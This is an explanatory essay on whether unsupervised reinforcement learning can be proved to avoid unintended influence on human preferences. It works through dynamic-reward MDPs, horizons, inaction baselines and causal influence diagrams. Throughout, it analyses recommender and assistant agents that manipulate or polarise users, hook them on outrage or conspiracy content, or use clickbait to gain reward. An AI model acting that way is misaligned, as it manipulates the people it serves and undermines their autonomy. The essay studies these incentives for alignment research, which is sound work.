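# Whether unsupervised reinforcement learning can be proved to avoid unintended influence on human preferences

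## What a proof would have to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs, language models and recommender systems, which choose what a social media feed shows next. Many of these programs interact with people, whose tastes and interests change with what they read and study. A program trained to maximize reward may therefore change what those people want, even though nobody intended it to.

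It would be good to have a proof that a given program will not influence human preferences in unintended ways. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists as an open problem how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Much of the work on this problem comes from Russell and his colleagues. The problem is even more important for programs whose reward no person supplies, because it is easy to assume that human preferences have no bearing on what those programs do.

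### Agents, rewards and policies

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a thermostat. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each step. "Markov", as *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* explains, means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which rewards count. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed,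 and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

If the world is small and its transition and reward functions are known, a computer can work out the optimal policy exactly. Otherwise, as *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) notes, finding a good policy requires learning methods. A policy found this way may not be optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies does not automatically apply to it.

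Here is a made-up example. A news app shows a reader one article per visit and earns a reward of 1 for a click. The reader is in one of two states, open-minded or hooked on outrage. The chances of a click are:

| Reader's state | Varied article | Outrage article |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hooked | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Suppose an outrage article turns an open-minded reader into a hooked one, a hooked reader stays hooked, and a varied article changes nothing. The reader starts open-minded. With a horizon of one visit, the optimal policy is to show the varied article, which yields 0.5 expected clicks against 0.4 for the outrage article. Over two visits, varied articles yield 1.0 expected clicks, while outrage articles yield 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Over ten visits, the totals are 5 and 8.5. So for any horizon longer than one visit, the optimal policy hooks the reader on the first visit, losing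 0.1 expected clicks then but gaining more later. The reward doesn't explicitly include changing the reader, but the policy does so because the reader's state is part of the world its actions can affect.

### Russell's argument about recommenders

Russell makes this argument about real platforms. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he argued that an algorithm gets the most clicks by sending a chain of content that turns people into somebody else, somebody more susceptible to whatever it can send them later. He rejected the reply that the only way to get clicks is to send people things that interest them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that the algorithm learns to make people more predictable in what they click. This benefits the platform only if people predictably click on something it can offer, since a reader who predictably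 never clicks is worthless to it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes the general claim that a recommender trained over a long horizon has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

The argument is about the best policy in a model, as Russell acknowledges. He attributes the claim to "the mathematical models that we've built" and points out that the social media companies hold the data that could settle it. A real recommender will find the manipulative policy only if the gain from changing a reader's preferences is large enough to distinguish from noise in the click data, and a platform may get most of its improvement more easily by predicting readers' present tastes better.

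The news app example also doesn't establish that a short horizon solves the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes clickbait that brings an immediate reward but later reduces the user's trust in the platform, so a one-step horizon favours it and a longer one does not. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive of this sort.

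### Influence, manipulation and unintended influence

Influence here means any difference between how a person's preferences, beliefs and moods develop with the system running and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by deceit, though writers disagree about where exactly it begins. Unintended influence is influence that the designers did not aim for and the person did not ask for.

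Unintended influence is different from manipulation, and either can occur without the other. A maths tutor that leaves a pupil fond of algebra has influenced him as intended, without manipulating him. A propaganda bot manipulates people, as its designers intended. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs at six every morning may turn night owls into early risers, which is unintended influence but not manipulation. The recommender in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) has both faults, because its designers want posts that suit each user's interests and do not want polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

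Forbidding all influence might avoid these distinctions, but Russell rejects that in the World Economic Forum interview. He argues that merely reading the *Financial Times* changes your preferences, and that we want people to become different people over time. Carroll and colleagues add that for a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, influence may be the main thing the user wants. A system proved to have no influence would therefore often be useless, so the theorem has to define "unintended", although which changes count as legitimate is in dispute.

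### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Unlike the recommender, which learns from people's clicks, an unsupervised agent does not appear to learn from people. But "unsupervised" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In machine learning, "unsupervised" describes where the reward comes from. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn from reward signals "derived without relying on human efforts". In a typical example, described in *SpeCal* (2026), the model answers a question several times, the program treats the most common answer as correct, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it does not. Other unsupervised rewards measure novelty or the variety of an agent's skills. In everyday speech, "unsupervised" means that nobody is watching. A recommender is unsupervised in the everyday sense but not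 in the technical one. A robot that explores a laboratory for the sake of novelty, while a technician keeps a hand on the stop button, is unsupervised only in the technical sense. From here on, "unsupervised" has its technical meaning, and "running without human oversight" refers to the everyday one.

Even in its technical sense, "unsupervised" rules out less human influence than it seems to. Lao (2026), in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, argues that the absence of labels does not imply the absence of human supervision. An object sits in the middle of an unlabelled photograph because a photographer framed it that way and somebody chose the picture for the dataset. Lao is writing about computer vision, but the argument also applies to unsupervised reinforcement learning, where somebody picks the questions, the starting model and the formula for the reward.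 Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, makes the related observation that many possible "unsupervised" strategies consist of reinforcement systems with cleverly designed objectives.

A reward can depend on what people want even if no person labelled anything. The absence of labels is a fact about how engineers produced the reward, but a proof that the reward does not depend on what people want would have to establish a much stronger fact about cause and effect in the world where the agent acts.

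### What has to be fixed before there is anything to prove

In a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell says that the only option is provably beneficial AI, backed by formal mathematical guarantees. Such a guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Russell's own results take this form, including one about assistance games, in which a robot must serve a human whose goals it has to learn about from what the human does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states that the robot is provably of non-negative value to the human, but only under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs.

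Proving that unsupervised reinforcement learning avoids unintended influence requires settling four matters first. One is which agents the proof covers. For example, the theorems of Everitt and colleagues cover problems with a single decision (which can be the choice of an entire policy) and describe what optimal policies do. They don't cover an agent that has learned a decent but suboptimal policy.

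A proof must also specify the class of environments, which for this question must contain at least one person and a rule for how that person behaves and changes. The choice of rule can determine whether any guarantee can be proved. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that tries to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. They model the learner either as someone whose average regret about past choices shrinks towards zero, or as someone who settles over time into choosing better options more often, with some noise. Depending on the setting and the inference method, they either prove a guarantee or prove that none is possible.

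A proof would also have to specify which features of the person count when measuring influence, and what baseline to compare against. A policy that always does nothing is a natural baseline, but using it requires defining "nothing" for a system that people already rely on.

Finally, the strength of a proof's conclusion depends partly on how certain it is, but more on what it establishes about people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes systems guaranteed to meet their specification from systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. For a system that learns from random experience, the probabilistic guarantee is usually the realistic one.

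### Three strengths of claim

A no-incentive claim is a theorem that the agent gains no reward through changing anyone's preferences. This means that cutting the path from the agent's actions through people's preferences to its reward would not reduce that reward.

A bounded-effect claim is a theorem that preferences change by at most a stated amount, whatever the reason. Write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, meaning everything in them that affects how they evaluate outcomes, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of doing nothing. The claim is then that

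$$d\big(P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi),\; P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is some distance between probability distributions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted amount.

An endorsed-influence claim is a theorem that any change to a person's preferences is of a kind the person accepts, by a stated standard. Carroll and colleagues offer one such standard, which requires every version of the person that could come about to rate having the system at least as highly as not having it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) combines endorsement with a bound by letting people's higher-level preferences limit, among other things, how far a system may shift their preferences or beliefs.

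None of these claims implies the next. A no-incentive claim holds for the robot vacuum, because it is rewarded for picking up dust and gains nothing from anyone's sleeping habits, but that claim doesn't limit how far the household's habits may move. A feed might satisfy a bounded-effect claim by shifting each reader's politics by at most one point on a ten-point scale, yet shift every reader in a direction she would have refused. The maths tutor might be rewarded for the pupil's later enthusiasm for maths, in which case the tutor has an incentive to change the pupil's preferences even though the pupil endorses the change.

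An agent that can only do nothing also trivially satisfies all three, because it has no incentive to influence anyone, has no effect, and leaves nothing to object to. A theorem is therefore useful only if it covers agents that accomplish something. This condition matters because in some of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the *only* policy that meets their endorsement standard.

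### All agents, or agents that meet a condition

A proof that unsupervised agents never have an incentive to change what people want would have to cover every reward formula that needs no labels, in every environment. A single counterexample refutes the claim. For example, an agent might be rewarded for seeing scenes it has not seen before and live with a person who likes the furniture where it is. If that person came to enjoy redecorating, they would supply new scenes indefinitely. An agent that could instil this taste, and had no easier source of novelty, would gain by doing so. Its reward uses no labels, so the universal claim is false, even if most other unsupervised agents are harmless.

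A conditional claim is harder to refute. The redecorating example doesn't refute the claim "If nothing in the agent's reward depends on people's preferences, then the agent gains nothing by changing them", because the example violates the claim's condition. But anyone who wants to rely on the claim has to show that the condition holds for the particular agent and house in question.

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that a proof that a superintelligent AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle. It gives the example of a computer for which someone has proved, from the circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that no program can alter a certain memory cell. A program can still alter it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side until the electrical disturbance changes the one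 in the middle. The proof contained no error, but real transistors did not match its premises.

That seems right about proofs of goodness in general, but not enough reason to give up on narrower theorems. Engineers calculate forces by assuming that beams are perfectly rigid, then check that those forces would bend a real beam only slightly. The assumption is false, but they can tell that the error is tolerable. It is much less clear how to make a similar check for an assumption about how a person's preferences respond to a year of recommendations.

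## Modelling preferences that an agent can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, which never changes. It can't describe a person who wants something on Monday and, because of what an agent did on Tuesday, no longer wants it on Wednesday. Carroll and colleagues extend the model to cover such people and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

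$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

The states $S$ and actions $A$ are the same as before, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, so the agent's action can affect both. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which gives the score the person would assign to a step if they were in that cognitive state, even if they are in a different one when the step happens. For example, the model can represent a sober person's views about what their friends should do when they are drunk.

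The main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. Showing the content puts him in the cognitive state "influenced" at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to "natural". His two reward functions are:

| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

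(The rewards for doing nothing appear in the paper's appendix, in an example about a tired woman and an AI personal trainer that the authors describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.)

The model does not specify what $\theta$ includes. Carroll and colleagues think of $R_\theta$ as the reward function that the best available method for inferring rewards from human feedback would produce for a person in that state. Such a method picks up moods, mistaken beliefs and hunger along with preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change of preference, but the model allows either choice. The choice matters because a proof about $\theta$ applies only to what $\theta$ includes. If $\theta$ records only a reader's political opinions, a proof that $\theta$ stays the same does not rule out that the agent damages the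 reader's attention span.

The paper also assumes that the reward functions and the transition function $T$ are known. That is reasonable when arguing that changing preferences cause trouble, since the trouble would remain even with perfect knowledge. But it is a large assumption for a proof of safety, because somebody has to supply $T$ for real people. The paper sketches a way to learn $T$ from data, but this requires, among other things, that two people in the same cognitive state would respond to the agent in the same way.

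### Why putting θ in the state doesn't settle who judges

A person's cognitive state is part of the world, so it may seem that we could avoid all this machinery by including $\theta$ in the state and using a single reward function that depends on it.

However, this reward function would have the form $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$, and it would have to return one number even when the evaluations under $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ conflict. Natural Bob, who exists before the step that converts him, scores that step −100, while influenced Bob, who exists after it, scores it 100. Including both cognitive states in the formula makes both scores available but gives no reason to use one rather than the other.

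The usual choice is to let $\theta_t$ judge step $t$, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $\xi$ is the full history of states, cognitive states and actions. A recommender that maximizes total clicks roughly follows this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. But the rule leaves out natural Bob's opinion of a future in which he is a contented conspiracy theorist, and that opinion may matter most.

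An ordinary Markov decision process can represent any rule for scoring histories. The paper proves this with a construction in which the state includes everything that has happened so far and the agent receives no reward until the last step, when it receives the score of the whole history. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the rule rather than representing it, and the paper compares eight candidates without finding one that works everywhere.

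Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person opposes in every cognitive state. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence in the original state, but 25 to inaction and 20 to influence in the changed state. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But an agent that keeps the person in the changed state collects 20 per step, and one that leaves the person alone collects 5, so the optimal policy is to influence the person at every step except the last. The objective treats the scores from the two states as if they were on a common scale, and it's hard to see what would justify that.

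### Influence and incentives for influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of cognitive states. Its probability distribution under inaction,

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

is the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

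$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective $U$ creates an incentive for influence if this inequality holds for every policy that maximizes the expected value of $U$. Bob's natural reward evolution is to remain natural forever, so an objective creates this incentive if every optimal policy shows him conspiracy content early enough to change one of the cognitive states in the sequence.

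The definition of influence has no threshold, so a policy that makes a reader 0.01% more likely to take up chess counts as influencing her, as does one that draws her into a cult. Almost any useful assistant would fail a test that allows no influence, which is one reason to want the bounded-effect claims introduced earlier.

The definition of an incentive also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. This reward needs no human labels, so the agent is unsupervised. Its optimal policy is to act at random. If random behaviour changes what the people nearby want, then every optimal policy influences them, and by the definition there is an incentive for influence. This is an odd use of "incentive", since the agent gains nothing from the change, and the narrower notion of an instrumental control incentive excludes such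 cases. Under the broad definition, however, proving that an unsupervised agent has no incentive for influence requires facts about how its optimal behaviour affects people, as well as a reward that doesn't refer to them.

### Bob under real-time reward

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the agent maximizes real-time reward. If it always shows him conspiracy content, natural Bob scores the first step −100 and influenced Bob scores each of the remaining $H-1$ steps 100, for a total of

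$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

If it always does nothing, natural Bob scores every step 10, for a total of $10H$.

| Horizon | Always show content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Mixed policies don't help. Waiting before converting Bob replaces steps worth 100 with steps worth 10, and stopping after converting him costs 100 straight away. So influence is optimal for every horizon above 2, as the paper's main text states. (A table in the appendix lists Bob's case as one where influence is optimal at every horizon, but that doesn't fit these rewards, since at a horizon of 1 doing nothing wins by 110 points.)

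If the reward for doing nothing were 0 instead of 10, both policies would score 0 at a horizon of 2 and both would be optimal. Under the definition, there would then be no incentive for influence, because one of the optimal policies doesn't influence Bob. But training could just as well produce the other one. A proof that there is no incentive for influence therefore shows only that at least one optimal agent won't influence anyone; others still might.

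Scoring the conversion much lower than −100, as natural Bob should if he really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, only delays the result. If he scores the first step at $-c$, influence gives the higher total whenever $H > (100 + c)/90$, so lowering the score from −100 to −1,000 raises the shortest horizon at which this happens from 3 to 13. Natural Bob could make his objection grow with the horizon, so that influence never gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob could respond in turn, without end. This seems right, and it's the same problem of a common scale as before. Natural Bob and influenced Bob assign scores as two different people would, and nobody has a principled way to compare them.

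### A theorem about when influence pays

Bob's case suggests a general pattern in which influence has a one-off cost and a continuing benefit, so that a long enough horizon makes it worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this. Their theorem covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions that also meet the following conditions:

- The person has exactly two possible cognitive states, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, in which they start, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$.
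- Transitions are deterministic.
- The person moves to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a particular state that it is able to reach.
- The person can never return to $\theta_{\text{old}}$.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns when it starts from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. This is the limit, as $h$ grows, of its total real-time reward over the first $h$ steps divided by $h$.

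Let $s'$ be the world state just after the influence action, and let $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ be the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon.$$

Then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon.

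The proof constructs a policy that beats all the harmless ones. This policy takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, changes the person, and from then on does at least as well as $\pi$. The opening steps may lower its total by a large amount, but that amount is fixed, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The policy's long-run average is therefore more than $\epsilon$ above that of any policy in $\Pi_{\text{old}}$, and over a long enough horizon $h$ its total is higher by more than $\epsilon h$. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many harmless policies, so some horizon is long enough for the constructed policy to beat them all.

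The news app from earlier satisfies every condition, with a gap of 0.4 clicks per visit between hooked and open-minded readers. Bob does not satisfy the irreversibility condition, because he returns to his natural preferences as soon as the agent leaves him alone. The result still holds for him, since an agent that never leaves him alone averages 100 per step rather than 10. The irreversibility condition seems to be there only to keep the proof short, and the same argument should work without it if the policy may depend on the time step.

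The other conditions exclude more real cases. People have more than two cognitive states and move between them gradually and partly by chance. They also change without an agent's influence, whereas in the theorem a person whom the agent leaves alone stays in $\theta_{\text{old}}$ forever. And "sufficiently long" may be very long. If a platform loses 1,000 clicks by changing a user's tastes and then gains a hundredth of a click per visit, it needs 100,000 visits to make up the loss, and most users won't visit that often.

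The bigger limitation for proving that an agent is safe is that the theorem works in only one direction. It gives a condition under which influence is optimal, but an agent can fail that condition and still find influence optimal. In an artificial example from the paper, the influencing path and the harmless path both have an average reward of exactly 1 per step. The influencing path gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the harmless path gives a small reward and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one.

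### Whether a short horizon helps

Since long horizons make influence rewarding, an obvious remedy is to shorten them, which does remove some influence. If changing someone's mind takes at least $N$ steps, an agent that trains over fewer than $N$ steps can't complete the change during training, so it never learns that the change increases its reward. Even when an agent has time to change someone, a short horizon may not leave enough time to make up the reward it lost in doing so, as with Bob at a horizon of 2.

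But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later, as in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting reader is worth 2 points on a visit where she sees news and 3 on a visit where she sees clickbait, but after one piece of clickbait she is permanently disillusioned and worth only 1 point per visit whatever she sees. With the shortest possible horizon, one visit, the harmful policy of showing clickbait is optimal because it earns 3 points rather than 2. Over ten visits, showing news every time earns 20 points, while showing clickbait on the first visit leads to a total of 12.

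Over ten visits, though, showing news nine times and then clickbait once earns 21 points, slightly more than showing news every time, because no visits remain for the loss of trust to affect. Whether the agent does this depends on what "horizon" means, and the paper distinguishes two meanings. If the horizon is the length of an episode, the agent shows news until the last visit and then shows clickbait. If the horizon is how far ahead the agent plans, and it makes a new plan at every visit, then an agent that looks two visits ahead always plans to show news now and clickbait next time, so it shows news at every visit.

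This exposes a gap in the definition of influence, whose sequence of cognitive states stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, the reader's state *before* the last action. Read literally, the definition excludes the last action's effect on her, so at a horizon of 1 no policy counts as influencing anyone. For clickbait to count as influence, the comparison has to continue past the last step that the agent optimises for. A proof that covered preferences only within the episode would allow an agent to leave people in any condition when it finished.

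The effects of the horizon can also combine. In one of the paper's examples, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but suboptimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16 onwards. Someone who tested this agent at horizons of 5 and 20 would conclude that it was harmless. A real system can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and point out that a horizon long enough to make clickbait suboptimal might make it optimal to addict users.

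A short horizon can support a narrow proof. Under real-time reward with a horizon of 1, only $\theta_0$ is used to evaluate the outcome, and it is fixed before the agent acts. The agent can't earn anything by changing $\theta_0$, so a no-incentive claim in the earlier sense holds. It holds for clickbait too, since the extra point comes from the click and not from the disillusionment. However, the proof doesn't limit how much the reader changes.

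Even the narrow proof requires the person to judge an action before it affects them. Suppose Bob instead rates the content after seeing it. At a horizon of 1, showing the content then scores 100, because influenced Bob gives the rating, and doing nothing scores 10. A user who rates a chatbot's reply after reading it is in much the same position. The proof also requires each step to be as short as it looks. A recommender that picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session is optimizing over the whole session, however simple each choice is. Shortening the horizon is therefore useful as one premise of a proof, but it can't replace the others.

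### What counts as doing nothing

All these definitions compare the agent with an inaction policy, which is easy enough to specify for Bob but unclear for an assistant that millions of people already use. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit an AI system's side effects, describes two versions of inaction. In one, the agent has never acted. In the other, it takes an action that we would regard as doing nothing, such as returning an empty string. The two are very different for a student who has relied on an AI tutor all year. She might have found a human tutor if the AI had never existed, but she will probably panic if it starts returning blank replies the night before her exam.

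*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction isn't necessarily safe. If someone tells a medical chatbot that he plans to double his dose, a blank reply is a bad one, so it isn't very reassuring to prove that the chatbot affects him no more than a blank reply would.

Using the person's starting preferences as the baseline would avoid having to define inaction, but it attributes all change to the agent. An agent penalized for such change would benefit from preventing people from growing up. The natural reward evolution is a better baseline in this respect because it already includes the changes that would have happened anyway. But penalizing departures from it creates a different problem, known as offsetting. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent that takes a vase off a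 conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. Similarly, an agent rewarded for ridding someone of a taste for cigarettes might restore the taste afterwards to match the natural reward evolution.

A common fix is to ask at each step what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point on. This removes the reason for offsetting, but the baseline then moves with the person. If a feed shifted a reader's politics slightly each day, each day's baseline would already include the earlier shifts, so the comparison would measure only the latest one.

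The definition of influence in a DR-MDP can also miss influence when outcomes depend on chance, because it compares probability distributions and not what would have happened to each person. Suppose that half of an app's users would become vegetarians if left alone, depending on chance events that the app can observe. If the app talked all of those users out of it and persuaded all the others, the distribution would not change. By the definition, the app would have influenced nobody, though it changed the outcome for every user. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes a similar point about an agent in a room that a person has a 10% chance of entering. It argues that the right comparison is with what this particular person was going to do, not with an average over both possibilities.

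Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, but argue that it is still useful for theoretical analysis. They add that designers should be more cautious about influence in settings where the policy is especially hard to define. They also list substitutes from social media research, including a reverse chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. *Constructive Alignment* likewise holds that the right baseline depends on context, and suggests comparing educational systems with a human tutor.

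That reply is good enough for the paper's purpose, because one example with a plausible baseline is enough to show that common objectives can reward influence. A proof that influence is absent depends much more heavily on the choice of baseline. In the clickbait example the agent has only two actions, and the paper treats showing news as doing nothing, a choice it calls somewhat arbitrary. If showing clickbait were the baseline, an agent that showed only clickbait would have no influence by definition, and an agent that switched to honest news would count as influencing people.

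A proof also cannot avoid the choice of baseline by covering every reasonable one at once, because no policy can match two baselines that lead to different distributions over preferences. If those distributions are a distance $D$ apart, the triangle inequality implies that the distribution any policy produces is at least $D/2$ from one of them. To prove a tighter bound on influence, somebody first has to decide which baseline is right.

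## Reading incentives off a causal diagram

Measuring influence against a policy of doing nothing requires a definition of doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by asking instead whether the agent can affect its reward through a person's preferences. They show that a causal diagram is sometimes enough to prove that it can't, even if nobody knows how strong the effects are.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

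One of their examples is a recommender that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts can change the user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect how often the user clicks. If $D$ is the decision about posts, $O$ the opinion and $U$ the number of clicks, the arrows are

$$D \to O, \qquad D \to U, \qquad O \to U.$$

This is a causal influence diagram. Each node is a decision, a utility (part of what the agent maximizes) or some other variable, and an arrow means one variable directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop, and none starts at a utility. An arrow into a decision means the agent observes the variable the arrow comes from before choosing.

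Adding numbers to the diagram produces a structural causal influence model. Every variable except the decision gets a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and its own random background factor. The model also specifies the probabilities of the background factors, which are independent of each other. The decision has no function until somebody chooses a policy, which becomes its function. Because all the randomness is in the background factors, we can hold them fixed and ask what the same user would have done after seeing different posts.

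Here are some made-up numbers for the example. Political posts always leave the user polarised, and apolitical posts always leave them moderate. Out of ten posts, the user clicks on:

| User's opinion | Apolitical posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 4 |
| Polarised | 2 | 9 |

Apolitical posts therefore earn 5 clicks and political posts earn 9, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

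### Clicks that depend on a changed opinion

To find how many of those 9 clicks depend on the change in the user's opinion, we can consider a user who sees the political posts but has the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. That user is moderate and, according to the table, clicks 4 times, so the other 5 clicks depend on the user having become polarised. Comparing the 9 clicks with the 5 from apolitical posts wouldn't isolate this effect, because switching to apolitical posts changes the posts as well as the opinion.

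Everitt and colleagues write this hypothetical quantity as $U_{O_d}$. $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have had if the decision had been $d$, and $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks that opinion would lead to if the agent's actual decision stayed the same. They call it a nested counterfactual because it puts one hypothetical inside another.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if a substitution of this kind changes its expected utility. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the agent's total utility and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ for what it observes before deciding. The incentive exists in that situation if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, the substitution makes a difference on average for at least one alternative decision $d$:

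$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0.$$

In the example, showing apolitical posts is such an alternative, since the difference is 9 − 4 = 5. (The 2021 paper leaves the choice of $d$ implicit. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, one of the two preprints it grew out of, spell it out.)

The other preprint, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used a looser test, which was whether the agent could earn more if it could control $X$ directly. Carey and colleagues object that a chess program would then always have an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. Similarly, a recommender would have an incentive concerning opinions the user held before opening the app. The newer definition excludes such cases because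 $X_d$ always equals $X$ when the decision cannot affect $X$, so the substitution changes nothing.

### What a missing path proves

The main theorem about these incentives is that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if you can follow arrows from the decision to $X$ and then on to a utility. "Admits" means that *some* choice of functions and probabilities for the diagram would create the incentive. So a missing path proves that there is no incentive, whatever the functions and probabilities are, but a path only shows that an incentive is possible.

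A missing path rules out the incentive. If no path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility, then there is either no path from $D$ to $X$ or no path from $X$ to a utility, because two such paths would join to form one through $X$. In the first case, changing the decision never changes $X$. In the second, changing $X$ never changes the utility. Either way, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$ for every setting of the background factors, so their averages are equal too.

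For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues take any path through $X$ and choose numbers that create an incentive. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which earns 1. But if $X$ instead took the value it has under decision 0, the agent would earn 0. In the recommender example, this is a world where political posts always polarise people and only polarised people click.

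Real users may behave nothing like that. If opinions had only a tiny effect on clicks, the diagram would look the same as it does when 5 clicks out of 9 depend on opinions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strengths of incentives.

A missing path is also a better guarantee than the absence of an instrumental control incentive. Suppose we change the table so that apolitical posts earn 9 clicks whatever the user's opinion. Showing either kind of post is then optimal. If the agent shows apolitical posts, the user's opinion doesn't affect clicks. The definition requires the opinion to affect clicks under *every* optimal policy, so there is no incentive. But training could just as well produce the agent that shows political posts, and 5 of its 9 clicks still depend on polarising the user. A missing path would rule out this dependence, because the first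 half of the proof holds for every policy.

### Predicting clicks from a fixed model

The paper's full diagram for the recommender also includes the user's original opinions and the platform's model of them, which the agent uses to choose posts. The posts can't affect either of these, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions are on a path from the posts to the reward.

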